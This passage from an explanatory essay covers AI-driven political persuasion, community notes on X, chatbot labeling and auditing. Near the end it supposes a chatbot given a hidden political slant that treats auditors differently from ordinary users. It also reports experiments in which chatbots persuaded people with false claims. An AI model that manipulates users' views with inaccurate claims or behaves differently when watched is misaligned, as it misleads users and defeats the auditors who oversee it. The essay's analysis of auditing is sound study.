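or 91% of the engagement it would have had without one. Amazon's slow deletions had a similar result. Most posts don't even lose that 9%. Earlier research found that, for 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, X never showed any, though some of those posts presumably didn't need one.

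Faster notes would help. If a note appeared after 30% of a post's engagement instead of 80%, the post would get only about 68% of the engagement it would have had without a note. AI may make faster notes possible. In June 2026, when X's program and another writer both proposed notes for the same post, X's program was first 60% of the time.

Yelp depends on advertising, as social media platforms do, but people use Yelp to choose a business and have little reason to come back if the reviews mislead them. People open social media for many other reasons, so false political posts may not drive them away. Advertisers could put pressure on the platforms by refusing to appear beside such posts, but they would have to know where their ads had run.

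This incentive doesn't prove that any platform leaves false posts up on purpose. X has built a program that corrects them, even though each successful note probably reduces its views somewhat.

### When people know they are talking to a machine

AI detectors don't protect people who have chosen to talk to a chatbot. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still shifted their opinions. Researchers also haven't found that labels make AI-written political messages less persuasive.

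Labeling product reviews as AI-written made them seem less useful, probably because a machine can't have used the product. An argument about tax policy doesn't depend on the speaker's experience in the same way.

It matters whether a chatbot's claims are true, but people are poor judges of that. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A company could therefore keep its users' trust even if its chatbot is inaccurate, much as a review platform can advertise its filter without improving it.

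The company could make its chatbot less persuasive by forcing it to write short replies at human speed, which reduced a chatbot's effect by 4.2 points. But users would find this annoying, and a propagandist running a downloaded model wouldn't do it.

### The pessimistic and optimistic cases

Pessimists can point out that every part of a disguised campaign is now cheap. Accounts cost cents, a small downloadable model can write arguments as good as those of a leading 2024 model, and readers often like AI text when they don't know its source. A platform that promotes whatever gets the most engagement may spread that text at no cost to the propagandist. Accurate detectors exist, but a platform that used them to delete AI-written posts would also delete posts by honest people who write with a chatbot.

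The link between liking a text and engaging with it is not certain, however. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written got fewer votes on Yelp, and most preferences in blind comparisons were small. Persuasive messages are also not necessarily popular. The most persuasive ones in the experiments were long and full of facts, and people may scroll past them.

Optimists have good evidence that the effects fade. The people in these experiments were also paid for their attention, and outside a survey they would hear from the other side too. AI can inform people as well as mislead them, and Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes shown on X each day has grown by 86% since AI writers joined. But an effect of 1.9 points that remains after several months could still matter in a close election if a campaign reached enough people.

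The strongest reply to the optimists is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics, so nobody has to lure them into a conversation. If the company behind a popular chatbot gave it a political slant, even a small effect could add up across all those users, and they might never notice.

Outsiders can at least test for this. An auditor can put the same political questions to a public chatbot thousands of times and check the answers, which isn't possible with a hidden network of accounts. If a fifth of the chatbot's factual claims were false, a random sample of 1,000 claims would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate. The auditor could then compare the error rates for claims that favour the left and the right. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning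 candidates made more inaccurate claims, even when told to stick to the facts. Such a test would miss a chatbot that treated auditors differently from ordinary users, so the auditor would also need some real conversations, shared with the users' permission.
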